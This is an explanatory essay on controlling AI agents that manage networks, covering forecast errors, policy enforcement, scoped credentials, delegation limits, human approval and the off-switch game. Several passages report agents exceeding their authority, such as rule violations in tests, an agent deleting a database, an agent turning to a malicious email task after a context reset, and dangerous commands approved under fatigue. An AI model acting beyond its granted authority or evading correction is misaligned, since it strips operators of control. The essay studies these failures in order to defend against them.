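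Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. If the true delays of routes vary with a standard deviation of *τ* and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the system should multiply each forecast's distance from the average by *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²). When both are 5 milliseconds, this fraction is one half, so a route that appears 8 milliseconds faster than average counts as 4 milliseconds faster. The operator needs a decent estimate of *τ*, because underestimating it would make the adjustment too strong and hide real improvements.

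The curse may also explain part of the overconfidence that Khaitan and colleagues found. The model kept only problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and that selection favours problems whose chances it had overestimated.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Comparing forecasts with what happened would reveal all of these errors, but that comparison stops working once a system acts on its forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that predictions can also negate themselves, as traffic predictions can. They trace the worry to the economist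 Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy enough to invalidate itself.

When a system reroutes traffic to prevent the overflows it forecasts, its record cannot show whether those forecasts were accurate. Suppose the same warning signs appear on 100 evenings, and the link would overflow on 30 of them if nothing changed. Each time, the system forecasts a 0.3 probability of overflow and moves the traffic, and it prevents every overflow. The staff see 100 forecasts and no overflows, which is also what they would see if the link had never been at risk.

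The problem gets worse if the system learns from this record. The warning signs in it came before 100 quiet evenings, so a retrained model will forecast almost no risk. The system then leaves the traffic where it is, and overflows return on about 30% of such evenings. *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (2024) describes this problem in cloud data centres. When software moves work off a machine predicted to fail, nobody can verify whether the machine would have failed, and training on such cases makes later predictions less accurate.

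Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, provided small changes in the model don't change the world too much and some mathematical conditions hold. The stable model fits the outcomes that follow from its own use. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) show in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that this isn't always what an operator needs. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more intensively when the assessed risk is higher. A stable score might be 30%, because a 30% score leads to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. But the cost-loss rule requires the risk without action, which is 50%.

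### Ways of checking the forecasts

*Shadow running* means letting the system make forecasts and choose changes without applying the changes to the network. Because the system changes nothing, the operator can check its forecasts against what happens. However, the operator suffers every problem that the system would have prevented. Shadow running also can't test the effects of the changes, such as whether the Lyon path could have handled the traffic, and its results go out of date as traffic changes.

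An operator that wants to keep checking after launch can have the system withhold action at random on a small share of occasions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose this for medical risk scores. Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can make less likely. For a randomly chosen group of patients, doctors would not see the score and would follow normal good practice. Developers would then update the score using data from this group only. The choice has to be random because patients whom doctors decide not to treat probably differ from the rest. Similarly, if an engineer cancels the system's changes only on evenings that seem safe, the results will look better than they would if the changes were cancelled on evenings chosen at random.

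On the Madrid–Paris route, suppose the operator withholds the change on 20 evenings when the forecast probability of an overflow is 0.3. It should expect six overflows if the forecast is right and about one if the true probability is 0.06, so 20 evenings would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. If the forecast is right, each withheld change saves $5,000 but adds $15,000 in expected losses, so the test costs about $200,000. If the true probability is 0.06, the test saves an expected $40,000, not counting the value of what the operator learns.

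Besides the financial cost, customers on those evenings get worse service for the benefit of later ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to withhold action is often the less ethical choice, because a degraded score harms everybody it is used on. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of their method grows only with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean four times the cost. Their argument works well for large numbers of similar cases but is weaker for a network link that has problems twice a year.

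Cloud companies already run related experiments. Microsoft built a system called Narya, which predicts failures of the machines in its Azure cloud, measures the effect of its own responses and adjusts them. Microsoft reported 26% fewer interruptions to customers' virtual machines. Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that Narya and similar systems improved their responses partly through A/B tests, which assign cases at random to one option or another. *Deoxys* (2024), on another Microsoft system, warns that a machine's condition can depend on what earlier responses did to it. Two tests on the same machine may therefore not be independent.

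Packets that share a link affect one another, so comparing rerouted traffic with untouched traffic can mislead the operator, even though it avoids leaving a whole link unprotected. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in tests of a limit on the data rate of Netflix's video streams. In ordinary A/B tests, streams with the limit got 5% lower throughput than streams without it, so the limit appeared to make congestion slightly worse.

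The researchers then used two very similar links between Netflix and an internet provider. For five days, they limited 95% of the traffic on one link and 5% on the other, covering about 14 million viewing sessions. Comparing the mostly limited link with the mostly unlimited one showed that the limit raised throughput by 12%. The ordinary tests had missed this because the unlimited streams on the same link also benefited from the reduced congestion. On the Madrid–Paris route, packets that stay on the Bordeaux link speed up when others leave, so comparing them with the rerouted packets would make the reroute look worse than it was.

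Untouched links therefore make a fair comparison only if the change doesn't affect them. Netflix had thousands of such links worldwide, but only two suited the experiment. Spang and colleagues suggest switchback tests as an alternative, which alternate the whole link between the old and new methods over time. These tests are more accurate, but they expose all of the link's traffic to a method that may not work.

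### When sound decisions clash

An otherwise accurate forecast can fail because it doesn't account for what other software is about to do. Suppose the Lyon path has 30 units of spare capacity. One controller manages traffic from Madrid to Paris, and another manages traffic from Barcelona. Each forecasts that moving 20 units onto the Lyon path will leave 10 to spare, and each would be right if it acted alone. Together they move 40 units and overload the path. If both then move their traffic back, the original links fill up again, and the cycle can repeat.

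Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review research on AI-run network control and conclude that no existing approach deals with this problem in general. Many of their examples come from O-RAN, a design for mobile networks that lets software from different suppliers control the same radio equipment. These programs, called xApps, act on timescales of 10 milliseconds to one second, which leaves little time for anyone to check whether their decisions are compatible.

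Researchers distinguish these conflicts by how visible they are. In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same control to different values. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) describes an emulated network in which one xApp kept reducing the radio capacity given to users to save energy, while another kept increasing it to raise throughput. The conflict was obvious in the settings but less pronounced in the performance figures, so a direct conflict is not always a serious problem for customers.

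Other conflicts are harder to spot because the programs use different controls. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) describes one xApp that changes the rule for handing phones between cells while another tilts the antenna. Both changes move the effective boundary between the cells.

Belter and Głąbowski describe an invented scenario in which a sound decision becomes outdated before it is carried out. An energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency bands a cell uses, because traffic is low and there is enough capacity without it. A check confirms this. Before the switch-off happens, a second controller forecasts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity, so the assumptions behind the first decision no longer hold. Belter and Głąbowski propose a separate software layer that records the assumptions behind each decision and checks them again before execution.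 In the scenario, this layer lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. They have designed the layer but not tested it.

Simpler measures can already reduce the damage. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) reports that giving one xApp priority over another reduced variation in download speed by 78% in a testbed. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) instead describes a method that uses the duration of a conflict and the confidence level of the forecast of its effects, and sometimes leaves the network to recover unaided. In simulation, this cut unnecessary interventions by 30%. Priority rules are easy to apply, but someone has to decide which goal comes first. A Madrid–Paris mandate that mentions only delay doesn't settle whether delay matters more than energy or the Barcelona traffic.

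### What a digital twin can show

A *digital twin* is a simulated copy of a network on which engineers or software can try a change before making it. It could have shown that the Lyon path had room for 20 units but not for 40, if it had received both controllers' plans. It can also estimate what would have happened on a given evening if the system hadn't moved the traffic. But that estimate is another forecast, so it can't replace observing an evening when the system actually left the traffic where it was.

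A digital twin drifts away from the real network as equipment, interference and traffic change. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) simulated two xApps that requested different transmission powers for the same cell. One method always chose the setting that the twin rated best. The paper's own method kept a running average of the gap between the twin's predictions and live results. When the gap grew too large, the method stopped using the twin and chose the best setting that had already worked.

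When the twin had drifted badly, always trusting it gave an average regret of 11.19 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.55 for their method. This is a strong argument for checking a twin against reality continuously, not only when the operator installs it. But the fallback needs a warm-up period, and it assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same, so it may handle a sudden change in traffic poorly. The optimiser's curse also applies to twins, so a system that tries 100 changes on a twin and picks the one with the best result will tend to pick one whose benefit the twin overestimates.

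Belter and Głąbowski separate the question of what an action would probably do from the question "Should this action be allowed to execute under the current operational conditions?" Even a perfect twin can answer only the first. Suppose the system uses a twin to test buying capacity from another carrier, and the result is a delay of 18 milliseconds and a bill of $4,000. That result doesn't show whether the operator has allowed the system to spend $4,000. An engineer could have the twin flag any change that exceeds a spending limit, but the operator would still have to set the limit.

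### A better forecast is not permission

The same reasoning applies to forecasts in general. In the four-step inference from the operator's goal to the system's authority, a better forecast mainly supports the claim that a change will keep delay low. Authority depends on what the operator has decided, and a forecast about the network doesn't show that the operator would approve of the change, let alone that the operator has allowed it.

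An operator can make authority depend on a forecast, for instance by letting the system use paid capacity whenever the probability of overflow exceeds 0.5. The operator still grants the permission, but the forecast determines when it applies. The model's calibration therefore affects the scope of the system's authority, and an overconfident model will meet the condition on many evenings when the operator did not intend to allow paid capacity.

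Emergencies are the hardest case for the view that a forecast cannot give a system authority. Suppose the system forecasts with near certainty that a link carrying ambulance calls will overflow in two minutes. Only another carrier's capacity can prevent it, the system has no authority to buy any, and nobody answers the phone. Few people would want it to wait. A passer-by who breaks a car window to rescue a child from the heat doesn't have the owner's permission either, and we don't think they should have asked first. If the forecast turns a forbidden purchase into one the system should make, it seems to have given the system authority after all.

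This reply has force, but it shows that acting without authority can sometimes be justified, not that the system has authority. The passer-by may still have to explain the broken window. The justification also depends on how serious the harm is, how little time there is and whether there is anyone to ask, and a forecast bears mainly on the first two. The passer-by can also see the child, while the system has only a prediction, and of the least reliable kind, because emergencies are rare. Most alarms about them may therefore be false, and there are few past cases for checking calibration. If the system acts, people may also never learn whether it needed to.

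An operator that finds the ambulance case persuasive can decide in advance which emergency powers to grant and when they apply. The system could then buy the capacity under a power the operator had granted before the forecast.

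## Writing down what the system may do and enforcing it

An operator that grants emergency powers in advance has to write them down, and where it does so matters as much as the wording. Suppose the rule is "spend no more than $4,000 a month on outside capacity". The operator can put this sentence in the prompt, the text that contains an AI model's instructions, and the model will probably follow it. Or the operator can set its purchasing software to reject any order that takes the month's total above $4,000. The limit then holds even if the model misreads the rule, loses it or makes an exception.

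### Rules in the prompt

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompt rules "Pretty Please" requests, which can guide a model but guarantee nothing. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a prompt makes forbidden actions less likely but cannot block one that the model proposes anyway. A separate checker has the same weakness if the agent can choose not to call it.

Putting the rules in the prompt still helps a good deal. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 without the rules broke them in more than 98% of the test episodes designed to provoke a violation. With the rules in its prompt, it broke them in 13% to 15%. Ordinary work presents far fewer such situations, but that rate is still high for an agent that can change routes unsupervised.

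A model may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a test that gave agents an organisation's general rules but withheld the details needed to apply them. The agents still committed violations in 40.7% of risky cases, down from 95.3% without the rules. A routing agent told not to overload a partner's network has the same problem if it doesn't know the agreed limit. Moving the rule from the prompt into separate software wouldn't solve this, because the software would need the limit too.

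Stating a rule in the prompt can even increase violations. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents from the financial sector, choosing from five actions. Isolating or restoring a machine needed approval, and a plan that included either action without recorded approval counted as a violation. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's violation rate from 54% to 47% of plans but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 36% to 87%. Claude's rate may have risen because the rules mentioned restoring a machine and so made it look like an expected step. The plans also went to a human analyst, so the model may have left it to the analyst to get approval.

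A separate program that applied the same rules to the finished plans removed all 466 unapproved actions. No plan lost a step that human analysts had taken in the same incident. However, 431 of the removed actions were restorations, which never appeared in the analysts' records, so removing them could not have counted as such a loss. Still, unlike the prompt, the program worked equally well on both models' plans.

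An external check isn't enough if the checker is another language model. The external models in *AgentPolicyForge* let violations through in 10% to 17% of episodes, about as often as the agent with the rules in its prompt. A fixed rule such as "reject any link cost above 39" gives the same answer every time and is quick to check. On simulated customer-service tasks, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median delay of under a millisecond per check and a change of less than 7% in total running time.

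### Separating the proposal from the change

In their survey of network control, Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the software that proposes a change from the software that carries it out. A language model could propose "set the cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link to 25", but it would have no credentials for the routers. A second program would check the proposal against the operator's rules and send the change only if it passed.

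If the model misreads its mandate or is misled by a malicious log message, it can only write a bad proposal. The second program may still accept that proposal if it breaks no rule. The separation fails if the model has a general command line on the router, because it can then make the change itself.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* calls this boundary the "verification wall" and notes that network engineers built similar ones before language models existed. VeriFlow, for example, sits between a central controller and the network's devices and blocks unsafe forwarding rules before they take effect. Such tools check only the properties that somebody has modelled. If the map of the network is out of date, a change can pass every check and still cut off a customer.

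### A specification for network devices

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) sets out detailed rules for the second program. Smith and Pai, who both work at the networking company Arrcus, draw on experience with live networks but report no test results. Their March 2026 document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. It expired on 25 September 2026, and no later version appears to exist. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), also an individual draft, discusses overseeing several agents at once.

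The framework is for agents that have direct access to a network device, consult a language model about faults and can change the device without approval for each change. The model only suggests actions, and the agent may carry one out only if it appears in a fixed *action registry* written by the agent's developers. The operator chooses actions from the registry for its *allow list* and can also keep a block list, which overrides the allow list. The agent discards any suggested action that isn't in the registry, so the model cannot add to its own powers.

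Each action in the registry has a risk level. Clearing a counter is low risk because it has no lasting effect. Restarting a BGP session is medium risk because the disruption is temporary, and changing a link cost is high risk because the change lasts. The operator sets a risk ceiling, medium by default, and the agent must ask a person before taking any action above it.

Each action may affect only one target, such as a single interface (the port where a link meets a router), and its values must fall within a set range. By default, an agent may make five changes an hour, and operators should not raise this above 20. It may change the same target three times in 24 hours by default, and five at most. An agent that raises a link's cost for the morning and evening peaks and lowers it after each would need four changes a day, which exceeds the default. The hourly limit applies to each agent separately,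 so if each of 1,000 routers had its own agent, together they could make 5,000 changes an hour without breaking any rule.

Ten prohibitions apply even if the operator wants an exception. Among other things, the agent may never delete a section of configuration, run arbitrary commands, change login controls, modify routing policy or alter its own rules. The ban on modifying routing policy settles an earlier question about the Madrid–Paris system. Operators normally set BGP preferences through routing policy, so the agent could not change those preferences to send traffic through a carrier that charges for it. A permitted change to a link cost could still have that effect by accident.

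### One proposal, check by check

Suppose the agent on the Bordeaux router detects that the link to Paris is overloaded, and the model proposes raising the link's OSPF cost from 10 to 500.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the action in the registry? | Yes |
| Is it on the allow list and not on the block list? | Yes, if the operator has allowed link-cost changes |
| Does it affect one unprotected target? | Yes, one interface on the Bordeaux router |
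| Is the value in range? | Yes, the range is 1 to 65,534 |
| Is the agent within its rate limits? | Yes, this is its first change today |
| Is the risk within the ceiling? | No, the action is high risk and the default ceiling is medium |

The agent opens a ticket and waits for a person, who has a good reason to refuse. At a cost of 25, packets that start in Bordeaux stay on the direct link, but at any cost above 40 they too would reach Paris by going back through Madrid, Barcelona and Lyon. The range check accepts 25, 500 and 60,000. The operator can set a narrower range, such as 10 to 39, which would let the agent move some of the traffic off the link but not all of it.

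Smith and Pai give switching an interface on or off as an example of medium risk, so if the operator has put that action on the allow list, the agent could shut its end of the Bordeaux–Paris link without asking anyone. This would also push the traffic onto the Lyon path, and more abruptly than a higher link cost would. An operator can prevent this by putting interface switching on its block list.

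Smith and Pai's single-target rule, which allows an agent to change only the device it is assigned to, creates a different problem. OSPF costs apply to each direction separately, so the system in the original Madrid–Paris case changed the cost on the routers at both ends of the link. If the Bordeaux agent acts alone, packets travel to Paris through Lyon, but the replies still come back through Bordeaux. The network can work this way, but the change relieves the link in only one direction.

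### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The overload in that example had already happened, but when the Madrid–Paris system rerouted traffic, delay was normal and the link still had spare capacity. Smith and Pai's framework is for anomalies that an agent detects by comparing current measurements with a learned baseline, and such an agent would have found nothing to fix that evening.

An operator could adapt the framework by treating a forecast overflow as an anomaly, but the check after the change would no longer work. The agent has to measure the target again and undo the change if the target's condition "has not improved". In the Madrid–Paris case, the link was healthy both before and after the change. Read literally, the rule would make the agent undo every change triggered by a forecast.

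If a lower load counts as an improvement, almost every reroute passes, because moving traffic off a link reduces its load whether or not the link was going to overflow. The agent could instead rerun the forecast to see whether the predicted overflow is gone, but then it would be checking the change with the same model that prompted it.

The agent also measures the wrong part of the network. It checks the Bordeaux–Paris interface, which it changed, but the new congestion would appear on the Lyon path. For forecast-triggered changes, the operator should test for harm instead. For example, the operator could require that no link on the Lyon path exceeds 80% load during the next hour, and have the change expire when the forecast period ends. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the change was necessary, but a bad change could at least fail it.

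### The autonomy ladder

Smith and Pai's limits suit an agent that can already change a network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* also covers less powerful agents and sets out a four-rung ladder. The survey distinguishes tools that read information, tools that draft a change and tools that carry one out. The last two kinds both support "writing", but only the third changes the network. Each rung combines a set of tools with gates that the agent must not be able to bypass. The survey also places 13 published systems on the ladder.

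| Rung | Tools | Mandatory gates | Systems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarise | Cited sources, removal of sensitive data | 1 |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries | Evidence for each finding, rules for stopping and handing over to a person | 7 |
| Planner–executor | Also draft changes and carry out approved types | Checks against policy and network rules, rollback | 5 |
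| Closed-loop controller | Measure and act continuously within narrow limits | Strict limits on action, constant monitoring, automatic rollback, regular audits | 0 |

The evidence gets thinner as the agent's authority grows, so it is thinnest for the agents that could do the most damage. Five of the seven analysts worked with real operational systems or incidents. Only one of the five planner–executors had been tried in an operational case, and the other four ran in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the five evaluations covered the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

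Thirteen systems are too few for firm conclusions. The survey acknowledges that companies may describe their internal systems only in engineering reports or not at all, so some operators may have good unpublished evidence. The gates are a proposed design that draws on older engineering practice, and nobody has yet shown that an agent with all the gates for its rung is safe.

### Credentials for one task

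The program that carries out a change needs credentials for the routers, and these can have their own limits. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a person's behalf within permissions called scopes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as permission to read files doesn't specify the task's purpose, limit how often the agent may use the permission, or expire when the task ends. A scope for writing router configuration would leave similar gaps.

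For critical infrastructure, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends issuing permissions only when an agent needs them and only for as long as the immediate task lasts. The Madrid–Paris system could receive a credential that lets it change one link's cost once, to a value between 10 and 39, before 9 p.m. OpenFGA's *task based authorization* describes how to tie permissions to a task. The software checks first that the user has access to a resource and then that the task does too. An engineer who can edit every router could then start a task that can edit only two of them.

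Purpose is harder to enforce than time, because software can't easily tell whether a change is "for" low delay. Somebody has to translate the purpose into targets, values and dates, and a restriction can get lost in the translation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an approved summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but issues a credential that allows the agent to send any mail. The mail service accepts a message to Bob because the credential is valid.

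To rule this out, Zhou and Zhang require that

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy permits.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. Controls stricter than the policy satisfy the condition, though they may block useful work. A credential that allows changes to all router configuration fails the condition if the operator approved changes to only one link.

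Permissions can also go out of date. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns that the authority checked when a credential was issued may no longer exist when the agent uses the credential. If the operator withdraws the agent's permission at 8.50 but the credential lasts until 9.00, the router will still accept a change at 8.55 unless something checks the permission again.

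How much authority a task needs depends on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for an adequate plan within their existing permissions, and to ask for more only if they find none. For example, a plan to reach Paris through Lyon needs access to link costs, while a plan that uses another carrier also needs authority to spend money. An operator that sees only the second plan might conclude that the task requires a purchasing account.

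### Passing authority to other agents

A system may delegate parts of its work to other agents (sub-agents). *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists ways to limit the authority it gives them. A sub-agent's authority can cover fewer actions, apply only under certain conditions, expire at a set time or require approval from several people. The operator can also limit how many times agents may pass authority on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at every step, so that a sub-agent assigned to measure delay cannot change a route merely because the agent that delegated to it can.

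*Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that existing standards can record a chain of who acted for whom without reducing anyone's permissions along the way. Such a record would help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the last agent in the chain from using all the permissions the first one had.

Several agents can together do more than the user authorised, even if each stays within its own narrow permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. Similarly, a routing system limited to five changes an hour could make 20 if it gave each of four sub-agents the same limit.

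Zhou and Zhang's solution is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. The agent must check what remains and reserve its part in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same item. This would also help with the two controllers that together overloaded the Lyon path, because the first would reserve 20 of the 30 spare units and the second would find only 10 left.

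A reservation doesn't help when the danger comes from combining different permissions. In an example from *Bounded Agents*, an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email uses both permissions to send confidential data outside the company. Software can prevent this only if it tracks what the agent has already read, because a credential alone doesn't contain that history.

### When one task becomes another

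Even without sub-agents, an agent can exceed its authority because its task changes as it works. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds go beyond the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes that software outside the agent should reauthorise it whenever the task changes materially. Such software could have stopped PocketOS's agent when it went from fixing a problem to deleting a database, and checked whether it had permission to delete.

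A task can also change because the agent loses track of it. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) cites an October 2026 OpenAI report about an agent whose context, the text it was working from, was reset partway through a job. The agent took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them. Zava proposes that the surrounding system reload the task and its permissions before the agent can use another tool. This would also restore limits lost when an agent condenses its context, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

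It is hard to decide when a new task has begun, especially under a mandate that never ends. Software can easily detect a new type of action, a new target or a new outside company, so it would trigger a check if the agent went from changing link costs to buying capacity. It would probably miss a change of purpose, such as raising the same link's cost but now to save energy. If the agent were left to report when its task had changed, the safeguard would depend on the judgement it is meant to check.

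*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* requires a check before every privileged action, particularly after a delay, a retry or a handover. This is practical if software compares each action with written limits, but much less practical if a person has to make each check.

### Rules written by users

All these controls depend on someone writing good rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested what happens when ordinary users write them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

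One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven extra ones. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
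| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Extra actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action and 14.5 points lower than with the AI reviewer, but only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

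Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

Not all of these approvals were necessarily failures of protection. A person who agrees to buy a lounge pass has authorised the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original task. But people in the other groups refused the same actions more often, so the permission design probably influenced the answers. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from selection, since people who disliked an action could rule it out beforehand and never see a prompt. Selection can't explain why the group blocked fewer extra actions overall. The researchers also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may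 have differed from the start.

Even a firm rule can be misapplied, because software has to work out which tools it covers. The experiment's classifier did this from each tool's name, description and expected inputs. In a separate simulated test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

Network engineers know their tools far better than these participants did and may write firmer rules, but an engineer who is unsure about an action can also choose to be asked each time. Under Smith and Pai's default ceiling, every change to a link cost works like an "ask" rule, so the protection depends on whoever reads the ticket.

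## Human approval, veto and reversal

When the Bordeaux agent opens a ticket asking to raise a link's cost, the engineer on duty may be busy with another fault and not read it until after the overflow it was meant to prevent. Asking before every change is one way to involve a person. The arrangements below differ in what that person sees, how much time they have and what the system does if they never answer.

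| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to respond | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The proposed link cost, the forecast behind it and the expected load on Lyon | Until the forecast overflow, perhaps an hour | The traffic stays where it is |
| Notice with time to veto | The same proposal, with a deadline | A fixed period, say ten minutes | The system makes the change |
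| Review afterwards | The change and its measured effects | No deadline, but customers already feel the effects | The change stays |
| Approval of the policy only | A rule such as "use Lyon if the chance of overflow exceeds 0.3" | Days or weeks, before any change | The system may not use the rule |

An engineer may see the same screen whether a change needs approval or is only open to veto. The two differ only when the engineer doesn't respond, in which case a change that needs approval waits and a change open to veto goes ahead. Silence during a veto period isn't consent, so the system's authority has to come from an earlier decision by the operator to let unanswered changes of this kind go ahead. Once an operator has approved a policy, nobody has to review the individual changes.

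Whichever arrangement the operator chooses, it has to send each type of proposal to someone authorised to approve it. For example, a purchase should not go to an engineer who may only set link costs.

### What asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot built to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot has a plan and three choices: carry it out, switch itself off, or tell the person the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. The paper examines when such a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, but the calculation also shows how much a veto is worth, which provides a formal case for asking before acting.

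Suppose a change to the network has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the operator and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20.

- Making the change at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking a well-informed person is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person allows the change if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

Asking is therefore worth 6 more than acting at once. It pays as long as it costs less than 6, counting both the engineer's time and any harm from the delay. The 6 is the expected harm that the veto prevents, 0.3 × 20. If the odds were bad enough that doing nothing beat acting, the gain from asking would instead be the expected benefit of the good changes that the person lets through. The theorem in the paper covers both cases:

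value of asking = the smaller of expected benefit and expected harm.

Here the expected benefit is 7 and the expected harm is 6. If asking takes no time or effort and the person always judges correctly, the value of asking is never negative.

A system that makes this calculation itself can get it wrong. If it overestimates the chance of a good result as 0.95, it will put the value of asking at 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the downside of asking is 2, the system will act without asking, even though asking is really worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. An operator would do better to decide for each type of action whether the system must ask. Letting the system ask extra questions may still help, since agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often in runs where they asked a question.

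### When the person is wrong, hurried or absent

The theorem assumes that the person knows whether the change is good and answers in time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this clearly fails for a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model adults who make mistakes, but assume these adults err mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers assumptions of this kind typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot should do for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics.

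For the example above, two numbers are enough. Let *c* be the share of bad changes that the person blocks and *f* the share of good changes that they wrongly refuse. Asking is then worth 7(1 − *f*) − 6(1 − *c*), which exceeds the value of acting at once by

6*c* − 7*f*.

Asking an engineer for approval is worth 4.7 if the engineer blocks 90% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. It is worth −0.5 if the engineer decides by coin toss, so the operator would do better not to ask. Time pressure makes people's decisions more like a coin toss. With two minutes to decide, an engineer may see that a link cost of 500 is in the permitted range but miss that it sends Bordeaux's own traffic back through Madrid.

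When nobody answers a request, the result depends on the default. Suppose an engineer always judges correctly and answers in time with probability *a*, and asking does not itself lower the result. A system that waits for approval averages 7*a*. A system that gives notice and goes ahead unless somebody objects averages 7*a* + 1 × (1 − *a*) = 1 + 6*a*. If the engineer answers half the time, these averages are 3.5 and 4. At night, when *a* = 0.1, they are 0.7 and 1.6, so waiting for approval is worse than never asking, which averages 1.

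The ranking reverses for a slightly riskier change. If the chance of a good result is 0.6, acting without an answer is worth −2. With an engineer who answers half the time, waiting for approval is worth 3 and giving notice is worth 2. A veto period therefore suits changes that would be worth making even if nobody reviewed them, and approval suits the rest. But many forecasts are too inaccurate to distinguish 0.7 from 0.6, so the operator should base the default on the results of similar past changes, and choose approval where there are few.

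### Approval fatigue

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, people who had it missed the event more often than people without it. People with the aid also followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

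Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve an AI agent's actions all day stop paying close attention to them. It reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concerned safe commands.

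An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

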